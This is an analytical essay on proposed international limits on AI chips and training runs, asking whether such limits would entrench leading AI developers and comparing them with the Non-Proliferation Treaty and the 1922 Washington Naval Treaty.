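Several researchers have designed worldwide limits on AI chips or large training runs. Most want to prevent catastrophes, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons or AI systems escaping human control, and they say little about competition between developers. No government has adopted any of these designs, so they show how people reason about limits but not what limits would do. They are still useful here because each designer had to decide what happens to the chips that companies already own.

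### Four designs and what they would restrict

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that an international agency had found to be regulating frontier AI properly. In a later phase, new chips might need a regularly renewed digital certificate and slow down or stop without it. That would give members some control over chips after the sale, but not over older chips already in use.

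*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a set amount of computation. Governments would set production quotas for chip makers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for makers of controlled drugs, and could adjust the quotas to allow for stockpiles. Buyers would have quotas too. For existing chips, the main control would be a licence enforced by firmware, the built-in software that operates a chip. The firmware would count the chip's calculations and stop it when it had used up its allowance, until an authority issued a new licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that firmware updates could add this licensing to existing chips within about a year, but a skilled owner might get around it. A developer could also split one large run into many small ones.

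The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that goes further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require governments to find existing chips and move them into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one, so an unmonitored owner could do little that the treaty forbids.

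This treaty would make a large stock of chips much less valuable for training. About 2,000 H100s could complete the largest legal run in 12 days, so OpenAI, with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could not legally train a larger model than a small rival could. But the treaty would exempt existing models that the authorities considered safe, so companies could keep running them. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot used 24 times the limit to train Kimi K3. Moonshot might be able to keep selling K3 while no newcomer could legally repeat the run.

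*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) focuses more on who has chips than on how many they have, and would let a legitimate company own any number. Its "compute security" means knowing where every high-end chip is and keeping chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the recipient. Inspectors would check that chips were still where the owner had declared them, and verify the disposal of obsolete ones to prevent secret resale.

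| Proposal | New chips | Existing chips | Use | Who keeps access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Large exports only to approved countries | Exempt | Regulation of frontier training | Companies in approved countries |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' Compute Pause Button | Quotas for makers and buyers | Owners keep them, under licence | Cap on the size of a training run | Licensed users below the cap |
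| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Tracking from the factory | Moved to monitored sites | Ban on large new training runs | Monitored operators, mainly to run existing models |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' compute security | Licence for each sale | Inspection and verified disposal | Few limits for legitimate owners | Everyone except "rogue actors" |

Any of these limits would depend on inspectors being able to check compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately with simple methods, such as counting the chips in data centres and installing cameras to make sure they stay there. It is harder to find out what the chips are being used for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to do this. Three rely on the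 chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The researchers conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but only after significant progress on the research problems listed in the paper.

### The entrenchment argument, premise by premise

The case that a uniform limit entrenches the leading developers rests on four premises:

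1. Some developers hold far more compute than others.
2. The limit exempts the chips they already hold.
3. Those chips stay useful for as long as the limit lasts.
4. Developers without them have no substitute.

If all four are true, whoever has the most compute when the limit begins stays ahead.

Compute holdings are unequal, but the leaders' are much closer to one another than to everyone else's. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, but about 50 to 90 times as much as DeepSeek reportedly had in 2026. A limit could therefore entrench the five largest developers as a group, while each could still overtake the others by using better methods or renting more chips.

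Lawmakers can choose whether to exempt existing chips. The American moratorium bill leaves existing data centres running, while the draft treaty would put their chips under supervision. The difficulty with supervision is technical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The paper cites an estimate that features built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them.

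That four-year figure depends on owners continuing to replace old chips with new ones. They could not do so if new chips were cut off, so a government that stopped new chips first would have to inspect the old ones or attach devices to them. Scher and Thiergart believe that engineers could design and test one such device, a secure processor that monitors the chip, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A limit imposed in a hurry is therefore more likely to exempt existing chips than one that governments have prepared for years.

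Belfield argues that the most advanced chips are hard to stockpile because better ones make them outdated within months or years. This is true under the agreement he proposes, where an excluded country's stock would lose its relative value, as China's early A100s did. Under a worldwide cut-off, however, stockpiled chips would not become outdated this way, because nobody would get better ones.

A change in methods could still devalue a stockpile under a cut-off. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what would happen if ever-larger training runs stopped being worthwhile. Chips specialised for inference might then become the scarce resource. Nobody could buy them under a complete cut-off, but developers whose existing chips had plenty of fast memory would gain on those whose chips were mainly good at arithmetic. The paper adds that large incumbents might again have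 the advantage, since they could be the ones with the right chips.

Buyers of AI chips have few alternative suppliers. Akimitsu reports that one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators. This figure probably leaves out most chips that companies design for themselves, because Google's own TPUs made up nearly a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2025. But TPUs are little help to a newcomer unless Google rents or sells them.

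A small developer may not need another chip supplier if it can combine its chips with those of other small developers. Training normally requires very fast links between chips, which keeps it inside one data centre. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research by Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual link capacity. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters, so the method would have to improve greatly before pooled chips could replace a frontier cluster. Better algorithms and openly released models are stronger substitutes for such a cluster today.

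Even if all four premises are true, the leaders' advantage might have grown faster without the limit. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. If this cycle exists, a cut-off should slow it.

### Followers who catch up during a freeze

Methods can spread between developers even when chips can't. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined which algorithmic innovations researchers could still develop under various caps on total operations or hardware. It concluded that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers could use their operations more efficiently, or run a small cluster for longer. If the paper is right, small developers could keep finding new methods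 themselves as well as copying those of the leaders.

Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, because better algorithms would let people build dangerous models below the treaty's training limit. If algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year, a training run at that limit could match Kimi K3's in about three and a half years. If the ban prevented such progress, newcomers would stay behind the best existing models for as long as the treaty lasted.

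### Fewer developers to oversee

Some people see an advantage in keeping the number of frontier developers small. Belfield argues that regulators can concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies because frontier training is expensive. Many steps in making AI chips also have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the nuclear goods that governments control internationally. Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls keep compute in a few countries, fewer governments have to agree to inspections.

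Frontier AI would be harder to regulate if its capabilities spread to many small developers. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a rule may then need all of them to comply, or governments may have to enforce it through the hardware, and that the technology for hardware enforcement is largely missing. A limit that helped followers catch up could therefore make the next limit harder to enforce.

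A regulator can easily find five companies but may struggle to control them. They can afford more lawyers and lobbyists than a larger number of poorer companies could, and the government may depend on their services. Outside checks also weaken. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that researchers without industrial-scale compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. The regulator would have to rely more on what the developers chose to disclose.

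### Power for whoever runs the controls

A limit on companies gives power to the people who enforce it. Under the draft treaty, a council with only the United States and China as its initial members would govern everyone's AI development. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would give up the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course is riskier.

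Remote switches raise the same problem between countries. Ansari expects countries that import chips to object if the few that produce them, mainly the United States, can turn those chips off. Researchers have suggested that several governments should have to agree before anyone can disable a chip, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

Checking how AI chips are used is harder than comparisons with uranium suggest. An inspector can check that uranium is fuelling a power station without learning how anyone uses the electricity. AI chips can be used to train a language model, study proteins or choose advertisements, and an inspector would find it much harder to tell permitted work from forbidden work without learning about the user's business.

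Officials can also favour established companies without meaning to. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that buyers with a strong record of compliance might earn exemptions from licensing, as long as they report every resale or relocation. That would save work, but a new company with no record would have to wait for licences that its older rivals no longer needed.

### Nuclear weapons in 1968 and battleships in 1922

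Diplomats have faced the problem of unequal existing holdings before, and two treaties dealt with it in very different ways.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no numerical targets and no deadline. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, 191 states have joined it, including the five.

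The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved the difference between its five recognized nuclear powers and the other members, but it did nothing to hold the balance among those five steady. The world's stock of warheads grew from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, and the later reductions came mostly through separate agreements and decisions by Washington and Moscow. The treaty also did not bind every country. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons and never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 before testing its own.

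Belfield expects critics to say that his chip agreement, like the nuclear treaty, unfairly allows some countries to have a dangerous technology and denies it to others. His agreement would be more open in that a country could qualify for chips at any time by adopting approved regulation, whereas the treaty's deadline for qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state passed in 1967.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the countries that already had the weapons. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers for each of the five main naval powers.

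| Country | Capital ships kept in 1922 (tons) | Limit after replacement (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 |
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 |
| France | 221,170 | 175,000 |
| Italy | 182,800 | 175,000 |

With a few exceptions, the five also agreed to start no new capital ships for ten years. They scrapped many old ships and many still under construction. The United States had opened the talks by offering to give up 15 ships it was building and 15 older ones. A country could dispose of a ship by sinking it, breaking it up or turning it into a target, and could convert a few unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers.

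Under the treaty, Britain's 16% lead over the United States would disappear as the two countries replaced their ships, while Japan stayed at 60% of the American total. The negotiators had started from existing strength, so the treaty did not greatly change the order of the navies in 1922. It probably had a much larger effect on their future strength. The United States had been building enough ships to overtake Britain, and its economy was several times the size of Japan's, so an open race might well have left Japan below 60%. Many Japanese naval officers had wanted 70% and still resented the ratio. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later.

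The treaty also moved competition to cruisers. It limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and the navies built many of the maximum size.

### Registering, capping, sharing and retiring chips

A chip rule modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would recognise developers that had trained a frontier model before a certain date and forbid others to train one. It would require good records of past training runs. This design would protect the leaders from newcomers more directly than any other, while letting them keep adding chips and competing with one another.

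A rule modelled on the naval treaty would first need a register of existing chips. Governments in 1922 knew fairly well how many battleships their rivals had, whereas Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales can be off by a factor of about 1.5. Belfield suggests starting a register with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These reports would cover most new chips, but registering older chips that have changed hands would require inspections and declarations from their owners. The register would also have to record who rents the chips, because a cap on owners would otherwise miss most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

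Governments would then have to agree on ratios. About 72% of AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, or roughly seven to one. If negotiators again based the ratios on existing strength, they would write that gap into law, and China would be unlikely to accept it. To reach the American–Japanese ratio of five to three while China kept all its chips, the United States would have to give up about 77% of its own.

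A cap on each developer's chips would change their shares of compute, whereas retiring the same percentage of everyone's chips would not. If each of the five largest developers could use at most one million H100-equivalents, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would together have to give up about 1.5 million, based on estimated use at the end of 2025. That is a quarter of what the five used. Meta and SpaceXAI would lose nothing. The HHI, a measure of concentration, of the five developers' compute would fall from about 2,219 to about 2,056, a slightly larger fall than if each of the five had instead added a million.

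Destroying those 1.5 million H100-equivalents would mean losing about $47 billion worth of chips, based on Scher and colleagues' price of $500,000 for 16 H100s. The loss would be smaller for newer chips, which cost less for the same speed. Inspectors would also have to watch the destruction, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose for obsolete chips.

Scher and Thiergart describe a less wasteful option, which is to convert a data centre by splitting it into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still run a model and send text to users, but it could not efficiently take part in a large training run. Leading developers would lose part of their advantage in training but keep most of their ability to serve customers, so this kind of cap would hurt their research more than their revenue.

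Sharing the chips would do the most for smaller developers. The 1.5 million H100-equivalents could give about 40 developers each as much compute as the higher estimate for DeepSeek. Belfield instead suggests that the United States and its allies run frontier training together as a public-private project. That would give more governments a say in frontier AI, but it could leave even fewer organisations training frontier models. If a government gave the chips to separate developers, it would have to choose the 40, and it might favour those with good political connections over those with good ideas.
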